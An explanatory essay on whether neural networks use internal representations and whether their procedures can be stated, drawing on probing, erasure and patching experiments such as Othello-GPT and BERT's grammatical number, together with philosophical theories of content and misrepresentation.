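# Whether machine-learning systems use representations, and whether their procedures can be stated

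## What the two questions ask

An artificial neural network is a computer system trained to do a task, such as recognising objects in photographs or continuing a text, by gradually adjusting a large set of numbers to fit examples. Nobody writes down beforehand how to do the task. Philosophers and computer scientists ask two questions about the trained network. The first is whether its internal states represent anything, as the marks on a map represent the streets of a town. The second is whether somebody can write down the steps by which it gets from input to output, so that another person could follow them.

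### How a network computes

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it and multiplies each one by a weight, a number that sets how strongly that input counts. It adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation, which goes to the units of the next layer. A layer's activations, written as a list, form a vector.

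Take a unit whose two inputs are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let the weight on the left pixel be 2, the weight on the right pixel −2 and the bias −0.5, and let the function replace any negative sum with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; 2x_{\text{left}} - 2x_{\text{right}} - 0.5)$$

With a left pixel of 0.9 and a right pixel of 0.2, the sum is 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.5, so the activation is 0.9. Two equally bright pixels give a sum of −0.5, so the activation is zero. It is also zero when a dark pixel is to the left of a bright one. The unit is active only when the left pixel is brighter than the right by more than a quarter of the scale, which makes it a crude detector for one sort of edge.

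Training sets the weights. Suppose the activation for that first pair of pixels should have been 1.5 instead of 0.9, an error of 0.6. A standard rule changes each weight by a small fraction of the error times the input on that weight. If the fraction is a tenth, the left weight goes from 2 to 2.054, the right weight from −2 to −1.988 and the bias from −0.5 to −0.44, and the same two pixels now give about 1.01. In a full network, inner units have no targets of their own, so the training algorithm measures the error at the final output, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

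Language models, the networks behind chatbots, mostly use a design called the transformer, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe for philosophers. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, and at each layer an operation called attention updates that vector with information from other tokens in the text, giving more weight to those that matter in the context. At the end it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, given all the tokens so far:

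$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. To produce longer text, the system adds a probable token and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Developers train the model further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers.

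In the programming language Python, a string of text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In an ordinary program that closes strings, a programmer has written this rule into the code, which stores the opening mark and prints the same mark at the end. Anyone who reads the code can find the rule and change it. A language model trained on Python files also closes strings correctly, but no line of its code mentions quotation marks. Its code specifies the layout of the network and the method of training. According to Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights.

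The difference lies in where the behaviour came from, and a network can fall on either side of it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) followed up a report that GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI, could write out the weights of a small network directly, with no training and no chance to test the result. One such network, a program stored as weights, played the arcade game Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were not zero. Two language models, which had the weights and the rules of the game but could not run the network, each translated it into a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried. The network's procedure can be stated in one sentence: two units register the ball's direction, four more use it to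 work out where the ball will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

Astra did much worse at recognising handwritten digits. Its written networks averaged 49.6% correct, against 96.7% for a trained network of the same size. Goworek and colleagues take this as a sign that there is no program for recognising digits to translate. The comparison is harsher than necessary, because Astra had no access to the images. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82% correct, and that method is easy to state but needs the data.

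### Two senses of "representation"

Philosophers call whatever does the representing the vehicle, and what it is about the content. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the streets are the content. In a neural network, the vehicle could be the activation of a single unit, the vector of a whole layer, or a direction in the space of such vectors. The content might be something like a dog's head, a curve, or the singular number of a noun.

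Researchers who study the insides of networks often use the word "feature" for both a property and the activations that encode it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from one well-known paper on image classifiers, where features are sometimes parts of the network, connected by weights, and sometimes parts of the picture, such as dogs' heads. Reserving "feature" for the property and "vehicle" for the activations separates two lines of research. One concerns content, such as whether a classifier represents dogs or only fluffy things, and the other concerns vehicles, such as which layer or units are responsible. An experiment that identifies the vehicle may not determine the content. The edge detector above has an obvious vehicle, its activation, but *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that a similar cell in the visual cortex could equally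 represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a patch of texture.

In machine learning, "representation" usually has a weaker meaning than this. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain the engineering sense as any internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. They note that Yann LeCun and colleagues described deep learning's methods as "representation-learning" in a 2015 paper that helped to define the field. Baker and colleagues give the loosest version, in which any non-constant function of some data represents that data. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and a network's hidden layers represent its input even while the weights are still random.

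This usage is harmless in engineering. It lets researchers ask which encodings separate relevant from irrelevant information, or which are easiest to learn from, without first settling a philosophical dispute. But every network has representations in this sense, so the question of whether networks represent anything becomes trivial. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that such usage turns the representational theory of mind into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

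The demanding sense adds conditions, and most naturalistic theories (those that explain content through causes and functions) share three of them. The information condition requires that the vehicle vary reliably with what it is about. The use condition requires that the system's later processing depend on that information, so that changing the vehicle changes the behaviour in a way that fits the content. The error condition requires that the vehicle be able to keep its content even when that content does not match the world, as an old map still shows a bridge that has since collapsed.

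The edge detector meets the information condition. Whether it meets the use condition depends on the rest of the network. If all its outgoing weights were zero, its activation would still track edges but would affect nothing. Researchers test for information by training a small classifier to read a property from the activations, and for use by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes. Neither kind of experiment by itself establishes what the activation is supposed to represent, and without knowing that, researchers cannot say when it is wrong.

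These conditions are widely but not universally accepted. Yetman omits error from his list and instead requires that the state support behaviour that holds up when circumstances change a little. Some theorists require much more than the three conditions. Millière and Buckner cite the view that a genuine representation must be available for conscious, deliberate thought in the absence of the thing represented, which would exclude the internal states of language models from the start. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report a marked lack of agreement across psychology, neuroscience and AI about what "representation" means. In the journal issue they introduce, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI's concept differs from that of the other sciences on content, error and use.

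### What it takes to state a procedure

Articulating a procedure means stating it in words, formulas or a program that a person can follow and that predicts what the network will do, both on new inputs and when somebody changes its internal states. "It responds to cat-like shapes" doesn't qualify because it predicts almost nothing, though it is easy to follow. Nor does a complete list of the weights, which predicts everything the network will do but is impossible for a person to follow.

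Lillicrap and Kording grant that the weights and the elementary operations together completely describe the network. Anyone who has them can compute the output for any image and inspect every activation. But they write that neither they nor anyone they know could say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Someone could work through the multiplications by hand and reach the right label without learning whether fur, ears or the sofa in the background had made the difference, and they would have to repeat the calculations for the next photograph.

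Lillicrap and Kording's explanation depends on whether a task can be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody knows a compact way to say how good a position is in the board game Go. Judging one takes many rules, and any few that a player picks out omit much of what there is to know. They suspect that recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from others, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns tend to hold them. If so, the obstacle lies in the task as much as in the network, and better tools for inspecting the network would not remove it. Lillicrap and Kording offered this in 2019 as a conjecture and allowed that somebody might yet find a suitable intermediate language.

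Researchers have been able to state the procedures models use for narrow tasks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained so that nearly all their weights were zero. The researchers then cut each model down to the smallest part, or circuit, that could still do a given task. In the circuit for closing Python strings, an early layer marks whether a quotation mark is single or double. At the end of the string, one attention step skips the tokens in between, finds the opening mark and copies its type forward, and the network predicts the matching mark. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections. This description is short enough to follow, and these tests support it. But it covers only one small behavior of a model far smaller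 than the leading ones, and OpenAI's researchers say that large parts of even the sparse models remain uninterpreted.

Millière and Buckner note that a network's circuits rarely match a simple algorithm exactly. More often the match is approximate, or the network combines many rules of thumb without a single underlying method. An approximate statement of a procedure can still be useful if it predicts behaviour in new cases, so a procedure can be stated more or less accurately.

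### One without the other

In practice, researchers tend to answer both questions at once. For example, the stated procedure for closing strings refers to "the type of the opening mark", and if the statement is true, some activation has to carry that information. This does not show that a network has representations if and only if somebody can state what it does with them.

A system could use representations even if nobody could state its procedure. In an experiment by Lasri and colleagues that Millière and Buckner describe, erasing the information about grammatical number from a language model's activations impaired its ability to match verbs to subjects. Some internal state therefore carries the subject's number and affects the output, and on most theories it is a good candidate for a representation that could be wrong. If the model chose its verb by weighing this state against thousands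 of minor regularities, each with a small effect in some contexts, the state would still represent number, but there would be no procedure that a person could follow to predict the verb. Nobody has proved that any actual model works this way, since failing to find a short statement of a procedure does not prove that none exists, but the possibility is enough to show that the two questions are separate.

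A multiplication table is the opposite case. The procedure for using one can be stated completely: find the row for the first number and the column for the second, then read the entry where they meet. Yetman treats such look-up tables as the main rival to representation in explanations of language models. The table stores answers instead of calculating them, so one that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. A system that ran entirely on stored pairs of inputs and outputs would not need an internal state that stood for a quantity.

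It is harder to decide whether a machine with sensors uses representations. Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots out of layered reflexes and promoted them as intelligence without representation. In his robot Allen, the first layer keeps the machine from hitting things, the second makes it wander, and the third sends it to explore distant places. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, agrees that in a clear sense such a machine does not represent its surroundings, because it has no model of the world to plan or reason with. But the states of its logic gates depend on its sensors, so one could say that they represent what the sensors pick up, and Brooks himself wrote that each sonar echo "represented a repulsive force". Müller concludes that these robots have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that they differ from it in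 lacking a central controller. Whether or not Allen uses representations, its procedure can be stated, because Brooks wrote it into the machine's design.

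## Information in a network's activations, and whether the network uses it

Researchers have to find out by experiment what information a language model's inner layers carry and whether the network uses it, because nobody built those layers by hand, as Rodney Brooks built his robot's path from sonar sensor to wheel. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three conditions for representation (information, use and error) into tests for language models.

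Researchers can cut a network in two at some layer. The part below the cut turns an input *s* into an activation vector *h(s)*, and the part above turns that vector into the output. Researchers can then test whether the vectors carry information about some property *Z* of the inputs, and whether the part above the cut uses that information to do its task. Information in this sense belongs to the whole pattern of vectors over many inputs. In the same way, a person who sees a flag on a pole learns nothing from it without knowing which other flags could have flown there and what they would have meant. Whether a vector is in error is a later question, because answering it requires knowing what the vector is about.

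### Reading number from the activations

In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer "cabinet". The model predicts the next word from its vector at "cabinet". Does that vector contain information about whether "keys" is singular or plural?

To find out, researchers collect many sentence openings, label the subject of each as singular or plural, and record the vector at a chosen layer. They then train a probe, a small classifier that receives only the vector and has to give the label. The simplest kind is linear. For two labels it is

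$$P(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where *w* holds one weight for each unit in the vector and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* and leaves the network's own weights alone.

Suppose the layer had only two units and training produced *w* = (2, 1) and *b* = −0.5. If "The keys to the cabinet" gives the vector (1.2, −0.4), the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probe puts the probability of a plural subject at 0.82. If "The key to the cabinet" gives (−0.7, −0.4), the sum is −2.3 and the probability is 0.09, so the probe classifies both subjects correctly.

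The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. In base 2, the two losses here are 0.29 and 0.14 bits, an average of 0.21. A probe that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of 1 bit on every example. Harding counts a probe as successful if its average loss on sentences it wasn't trained on is below some threshold.

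Such a loss puts a floor under the amount of information in the vectors. Mutual information measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property. Uncertainty before is the entropy *H(Z)*, and uncertainty afterwards is the conditional entropy *H(Z | h)*. No probe's expected loss *L* can be smaller than the uncertainty that remains, so

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - L$$

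If half the subjects are plural, *H(Z)* is one bit. An average probe loss of 0.21 bits over a large test set would then mean that the vectors carry at least 0.79 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural. They may carry more that this probe did not extract.

### Why a successful probe proves little

Because a probe learns from examples, it may learn the task itself rather than read off an answer the network has already worked out. Suppose the vector only identifies the word "keys" by some arbitrary code. A probe with enough capacity could memorise which codes go with "plural". It would do well on new sentences containing the same nouns, but the knowledge of which nouns are plural would be in the probe.

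In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, which they called a control task. The experimenter gives each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can get them right only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

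$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose two probes both identify grammatical number correctly in 97% of test sentences, but one also gets 95% of the random labels right and the other gets 60%. Their selectivities are 2 and 37 points, and only the second probe's score is good evidence about the network. Yetman also recommends control tasks to filter out probes that reach a low error by memorisation.

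A selective probe runs into another difficulty. The number of the subject was in the sentence all along. Anybody who reads English can tell that "The keys to the cabinet" has a plural subject, and no amount of computation on a sentence can add information about it. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality:

$$I(Z; h(s)) \;\leq\; I(Z; s)$$

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that if the sentence can be recovered from the network's vectors, those vectors hold exactly as much information about grammatical number as the raw text does, so finding that information in the vectors shows almost nothing. They also objected to the preference for weak probes, because the strongest available probe gives the best estimate of how much information a vector holds.

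A network can rearrange information to make it easier to extract. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output carries the identity of the object in view, although the brain needs several more stages of processing before a simple readout could recover it. Similarly, only people with the key can recover the original text from an encrypted file.

Researchers disagree about whether probes should be strong or weak, but the answer mostly depends on what the probe is for. Harding separates probes that locate information from probes that serve as proxies for the network's later layers, estimating what those layers could extract. The strongest probe is best for measuring total information. A proxy should resemble the network's own machinery, and she suggests using a linear probe that no smaller probe of its family can match. Much of a network's computation consists of linear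 steps, so the next layer can probably read whatever a linear probe can. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt in which an adult can surely follow any clues a child can. But an adult may also follow clues that defeat a child, and the network may likewise read information that a linear probe can't. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, and researchers do better to try several kinds of probe.

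Even a well-chosen probe may track a related property instead of the intended one. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes on the activations of LLaMA, a Meta language model, to separate true statements from false ones. The probes reached accuracies between 72.2% and 97.3%, but accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" could produce this pattern, because it would classify "Paris is not the capital of France" the same way as "Paris is the capital of France". Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes had picked up something like "is a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia".

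Yetman replies that such a probe still shows that the activations carry some information about truth, through whatever correlates with truth in the training set. This is correct but helps little, because the correlation vanishes when the sentences change. For grammatical number, the obvious confounds are the number of the nearest noun and the ending "-s". Researchers can control for both by testing on subjects such as "The children near the fence", which is plural without an "-s" and has a singular noun beside the verb.

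### Changing the activations

None of these checks shows that the later layers depend on the information the probe found. To test that, researchers change activations during a run and watch the output.

The bluntest way to test whether a network uses information in its activations is ablation. The experimenter replaces the value of a unit, or of a whole vector at one layer, with zero or with its average over many inputs, then runs the rest of the computation. If the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" drops to that of "is", the ablated part affected the prediction. But a whole vector carries much besides grammatical number, such as which words have occurred and what the text is about. Deleting it would harm almost any task, so the drop would be weak evidence that the network uses the vector's information about number in particular.

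Erasure is more selective. A linear probe's weights mark out a direction in the space of activations, and the experimenter removes from each vector just the part that affects the probe's answer:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Removing the direction of the earlier two-unit probe changes (1.2, −0.4) to (0.6, −0.7), so the probe's sum is zero and its output is 0.5. The vector for "The key to the cabinet" becomes (0.22, 0.06), and the output is again 0.5. This probe can no longer distinguish the two sentences, but a second one might do so along a different direction. Iterative null-space projection therefore trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes its direction as well, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. The experimenter then passes the altered vectors to the later layers and compares the model's verbs before and after the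 change.

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it, and it needs two sentences that differ in one respect:

1. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The keys to the cabinet", but at one chosen layer and word, substitute the saved vector for the model's own.
3. Let the run finish and see how far the prediction has moved from "are" towards "is".
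4. Repeat for other layers and words, to find out where a substitution has an effect.

A convenient measure is the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is". If this is +4 in the normal plural run, −4 in the singular run and −2 after the substitution, the patch has moved the prediction three quarters of the way from the plural result to the singular one. Patching inserts a vector that the network produces for some sentence, whereas replacing the vector with zeros may give the later layers an input they never normally receive, so their response may be an artefact.

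Harding sets strict conditions for concluding that the information was used. The intervention must make every plausible successful probe for the property less certain, not only the probe that guided the edit. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Her example is BERT, a Google language model that fills in a missing word, completing "The man with the children [blank] at us". Suppose an edit meant to remove grammatical number makes "waves" and "wave" equally likely. Losing the number information could explain the error, but the edit might also have scrambled the model's information about which words depend on which, and that damage could equally have caused it.

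The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are" after "the man with the children". Removing information about grammatical number should bring both close to 50%. If the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", its performance has dropped, but it has lost tense and kept number.

Experiments can only approximate these terms, since nobody can train a probe for every property a vector might encode. Harding advises controlling for any property that might plausibly help explain the behaviour, making the smallest edit that works, and comparing its effect with that of a random edit of the same size. She treats the evidence for use as a matter of degree, which seems right.

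An intervention with no effect is harder to interpret. Networks often hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy can change nothing even though the network was using it. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike coincide. Either would have been enough, so preventing only one would not have saved the house. His remedy is to rerun the network and disable the candidate causes in turn. This works well for two known causes, but with twenty candidate states there are over a million combinations to disable, and the experimenter may not know all the candidates.

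### Erasing grammatical number

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri et al., 2022) studied how BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects, and removed number from the model's activations. Nobody can do this task reliably without knowing the subject's number, so if BERT does it, number must get from the noun to the verb somehow. The researchers could then ask whether this information passed through the states their probes had found.

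The researchers measured how the erasure affected BERT's choice of verbs and how well probes could still recover grammatical number from its inner layers. Both changed, and to a similar extent. This agreement is stronger evidence that BERT uses the information than a fall in performance alone, since there would be no reason to expect an edit that merely damaged the network to impair its verb choice to the same extent as it removed number.

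They also found that BERT encodes number for nouns and for verbs along perpendicular directions. A single number probe trained on all words would mix these two encodings, and erasing only the noun encoding would leave the verb encoding intact. The interventions also located the layers in which number passes from noun to verb. It passes through words in between, so an experiment that patched only the subject and the verb would have missed part of the path.

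Together these results meet the use condition about as well as any experiment on a language model has, but they do not show how general the ability is. Millière and Buckner report a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues that trained models only on text in which the verb directly follows its subject. There, "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" always give the same verb form. The trained models still chose the right form in new sentences with many words between subject and verb, so they had learned to rely on whether the subject was singular or plural.

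### Othello-GPT

The experiment that appears most often in arguments about whether networks represent anything uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the current colours of discs all over the board, and these keep changing.

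Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of transcripts of Othello games. Yetman describes each transcript as only a sequence of moves, such as "A4, E6, B3", with nothing about the rules or even the existence of a board. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a game and counted how often its next move was legal. At its best, the model made a legal move 99.99% of the time.

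To check whether the model had memorised its transcripts, Li and colleagues trained it again on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching structure of all possible games. They then tested it on ordinary games, many of which included positions missing from its training data. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time. A table of stored sequences would have had no entry for those positions, so Yetman concludes that the model was not relying on one.

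Behaviour alone doesn't show how a model completed a task. Yetman imagines a driver who picks up her children from school after setting out from somewhere new. She may have used a map, tried every street, or followed a habit, such as taking every right turn, that happened to lead to the school.

Li and colleagues used probes to look for a map of the board in the model's activations. For each square, they trained a classifier to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Only non-linear probes succeeded, so it was unclear whether the model had computed the state of the board or whether the more powerful probes had computed part of it themselves.

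Neel Nanda and colleagues took the same trained model and changed the labels. They asked whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, and a linear probe could now read the board. Some arithmetic shows why the labels make such a difference. Write *m* = +1 for a square that is "mine" and −1 for "yours", and *t* = +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then the colour of the disc is

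$$c = m \times t$$

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add up its inputs with weights, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* has the right sign in all four cases. So if the model encodes "mine" and "yours" along a direction, a linear probe that looks for black and white will fail even though the information is present. The failure of the original linear probes was due to the researchers' choice of categories, which is a good reason to be careful with negative results from probes.

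In a transformer, each word or move has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. To test whether the model used the information, Nanda and colleagues added a vector to this stream at each layer to flip one square from "yours" to "mine" or vice versa, and compared the model's predictions before and after.

When a row begins with an empty square, then one of "yours", then one of "mine", the player to move may play on the empty square because that traps the middle disc. If an edit to the activations turns the middle square into "mine", there is no disc to trap, and the move becomes illegal unless another line allows it. The transcript has not changed, so a model that chose its move from the transcript without using the edited information would still predict the same square. In the experiment, the predictions changed to fit the edited board.

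Nanda and colleagues later found that as a game goes on, the model often computes its next move before it has computed the board, which suggests that it doesn't always use the board to choose a move. Towards the end almost every empty square is a legal move, so a model can predict legal moves well just by tracking which squares are empty.

The other complication is how the model works out the state of the board. Millière and Buckner, citing 2024 work by a researcher writing as jylin04 with colleagues and by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, report that the model seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics" rather than the single rule about trapped lines that a person could apply to every square. These heuristics are a large number of separate rules, each covering a few squares. Some of them conflict, but together they usually give the right answer. One such rule might be that if somebody has just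 played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the disc on B4 has probably been flipped.

Othello-GPT can represent the board even if it computes the board state with many local heuristics. A clerk could keep an accurate map by following hundreds of unrelated instructions, and drivers could still find their way with it. The flipping experiment tests how the network uses the board state, so the heuristics that produce that state don't undermine its result. They do count against the idea that the model has learned Othello's rule as a player would state it. They also suggest that the model should make mistakes in unusual positions where the local rules combine to give the wrong board state.

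The model also shows no signs of planning. Millière and Buckner note in their 2026 survey that some cognitive scientists would speak of a "world model" only if the system could run it forward to try out possible moves and their consequences. They add that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board state in this way. The state guides only the next move. This is not surprising, since the model was trained only to continue transcripts and was not rewarded for winning.

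Training of this kind can produce more than heuristics. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues with a transformer that had to trace variables through short programs, in which one variable takes its value from another, which takes its value from a third. The researchers intervened on its activations and found that it had learned to use its vectors as a kind of memory with addresses, and that its attention steps moved values along the chain whatever the variables were. The model learned shallow rules of thumb first and the general method later. The evidence is more mixed for language models trained on ordinary text. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that such models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that what they have learned about the world can override it when a valid conclusion is false.

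### From carrying information to using it

The experiments on number and on Othello establish different things at different stages, and Baker and colleagues provide a scale for classifying them. They distinguish four aspects of an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it has a usable format, and whether the system uses it. They use these aspects to define three levels at which scientists speak of representation.

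At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also bear on the system's goals or have a format that the system could exploit, and the standard evidence is a linear probe. At Level 3, the state must play a causal role in what the system does, and the standard evidence is an intervention. For a language model, this means that altering the state should predictably affect the output. This framework does not treat a higher level as better science. A researcher who wants to reuse a network's activations to train it on a new task needs only information in a usable format, whether or not the original network ever used it.

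In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues held at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some participants said they thought of representation at a higher level than they claimed in their papers, and none said the reverse. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result is what one would expect if it is harder to show that a system uses information than to show that the information is there.

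Li and colleagues' non-linear probes put Othello-GPT's board state at Level 1, because they showed that the information was in the activations but not that later layers could easily access it. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" brings it to Level 2. The flipped squares bring it to Level 3, because the edits changed the predicted moves in the direction that the altered board required. BERT's encoding of grammatical number also reaches Level 3 through an intervention, in this case erasure.

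The level assigned to Othello-GPT's board state depends on the stage of the game. In the opening and middle game, the colours of the discs determine which moves are legal, and the model's choice of move depends on its board state. Near the end, the model's move is sometimes fixed before it finishes computing the board. In those games, a probe can still read the colours from the later layers, but they are computed too late to affect the move. The board state in those layers is at Level 2, meaning that the information is in a usable format but the model does not use it.

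## What an internal state is about, and when it is wrong

Flies reliably cause a certain neural state in a frog, and the state makes the frog snap at whatever is in front of it. Occasionally a bee causes the state, and the frog snaps at the bee. The state carries information about flies and the frog's behaviour depends on it, so it would pass both kinds of test that researchers have run on BERT and Othello-GPT. Passing them doesn't explain why the state is about flies, or why it is wrong when a bee causes it.

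### The disjunction problem

On the simplest theory of content, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. Millière and Buckner illustrate a problem with this theory using a frog. If flies and sometimes bees cause a state in the frog, the state's content is "fly or bee", so the frog makes no mistake when the cause is a bee. If drifting seeds also cause the state, its content includes them too, and again there is no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because each apparent error only adds another "or" to the content.

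Better statistics about when a state occurs don't determine which occurrences are mistakes. Suppose the state occurs for 95% of passing flies and 20% of passing bees. These figures measure how well it separates the two insects, but they don't establish that its occurrences for bees are mistakes. A probe has an error rate only relative to labels that the experimenter chose. If a probe classifies a model's vector for "The key to the cabinets" as plural, that is an error when the label is the grammatical number of the subject, but correct when the label is that of the nearest noun.

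It is similarly difficult to say which step in a causal chain an internal state is about. Light reflects off a dog, forms an image on the retina and sets off activity in the brain. Landau and Keren point out that the brain state varies with the dog, the light and the retinal image. Correlation alone therefore does not determine which of them the state is about.

Fodor's own solution was to ask whether one cause's effect depends on another's. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, uses an example from this theory in which a cleverly painted mule makes somebody think of a zebra. Painted mules would not have this effect if zebras didn't, but zebras would still have it if nobody ever painted a mule. The thought is therefore about zebras, and the mule causes an error. This works because the mule imitates a zebra, but the bee is harder. Bees and flies both set off the frog's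 state by being small, dark and moving, and neither link seems to depend on the other.

### What a state was selected for

Most theories that explain content through natural causes also appeal to a state's history. Frogs with a state caused by flies ate better and left more offspring, so frogs have the state today because of its link with flies, not bees. Responding to flies is therefore the state's function, and the state fails to perform that function when a bee causes it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the same account of edge-detecting neurons in the visual cortex. Natural selection kept these neurons because their activity correlated with real edges, so a neuron misrepresents when it fires without an edge or stays silent in front of one.

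Philosophers call such theories teleosemantic, and the classic versions are Ruth Millikan's and Fred Dretske's from the 1980s. Later theorists disagree about the frog. On Karen Neander's version, a perceptual state represents the feature it has the function of responding to, which for a toad hunting flies is a small, dark, moving object. A bee fits that description, so a toad that snaps at one has represented it correctly but been unlucky. On Nicholas Shea's theory, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies to AI, content depends on what explains why the behaviour persisted. Frogs kept snapping at small dark things because most of them were flies, or because most were nutritious. If the content is "fly", the frog has misrepresented the bee. If it is "food", the answer depends on whether the frog can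 digest the bee. So a history of selection makes error possible but doesn't always settle which cases are errors.

The best-known objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by accident assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. The copy talks and acts as the original would, but its brain states have no history, so on a strict selection theory they are about nothing. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts this for the creature's first moments, but holds that its states acquire functions, and so content, once it acts, gets feedback and settles into habits that work.

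The theory can apply to neural networks if learning, like evolution, can supply functions. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection because weight settings that reduce the training error tend to survive. The main difference is that mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. They think this does not matter, because either process defines a goal that a system can pursue normally or abnormally, and that is enough for an internal state to be wrong.

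GPT-6 Astra wrote out the weights of its Breakout player directly, so no training shaped the units that register the ball's direction. Millière and Buckner allow that a designer's intentions, rather than training, may sometimes give units their function. Here the designer was a language model, and philosophers dispute whether language models have intentions.

### Structures that match

A street map does not work like a fly detector. What makes it useful is that the arrangement of marks on the paper matches the arrangement of the streets. A structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves relations in this way. If *f* assigns each internal state to something outside the system, *R* is a relation among the states and *S* a relation among the outside things, then for every pair of states

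$$R(a, b) \iff S(f(a), f(b))$$

The standard biological example is the rat's place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is at a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, so connection strength among the cells plays the role of *R*, and nearness among the places plays the role of *S*. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest path to a goal before the rat moves.

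Matches of this kind are very easy to find. Rank any ten neurons by colour, from pale to dark, and any ten cities by latitude, then pair them off in order, and the correspondence is perfect. Williams therefore counts a correspondence only if the system exploits it, and he divides this into two conditions, drawing on Shea:

- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing has to respond to the internal relation. Nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so their colour represents nothing.
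- **Success relevance.** The system has to do better at its tasks because the internal structure matches the outside one. By chance, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids have no bearing on whether the frog eats.

An internal state is then wrong when a structure that the system relies on doesn't match what it represents, as when a map shows a bridge in the wrong place.

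Researchers have found many correspondences between language models' activations and the world. Abdou and colleagues showed in 2021 that words for similar colours produce similar activations, in a pattern that modestly matches the space of perceived colours. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from language models' activations. But people also use words for similar colours in similar sentences, so the model might be exploiting a fact about language. Its activations might match the colours only because they match the statistics of colour words, which themselves match the colours.

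There is some evidence that a model's later layers are causally sensitive to at least one relation between vectors. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model names the capital of Poland, it adds a particular vector at certain layers, which changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in other contexts, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The experiment does not show whether the relation stands for the link between countries and capitals or a link between two groups of words.

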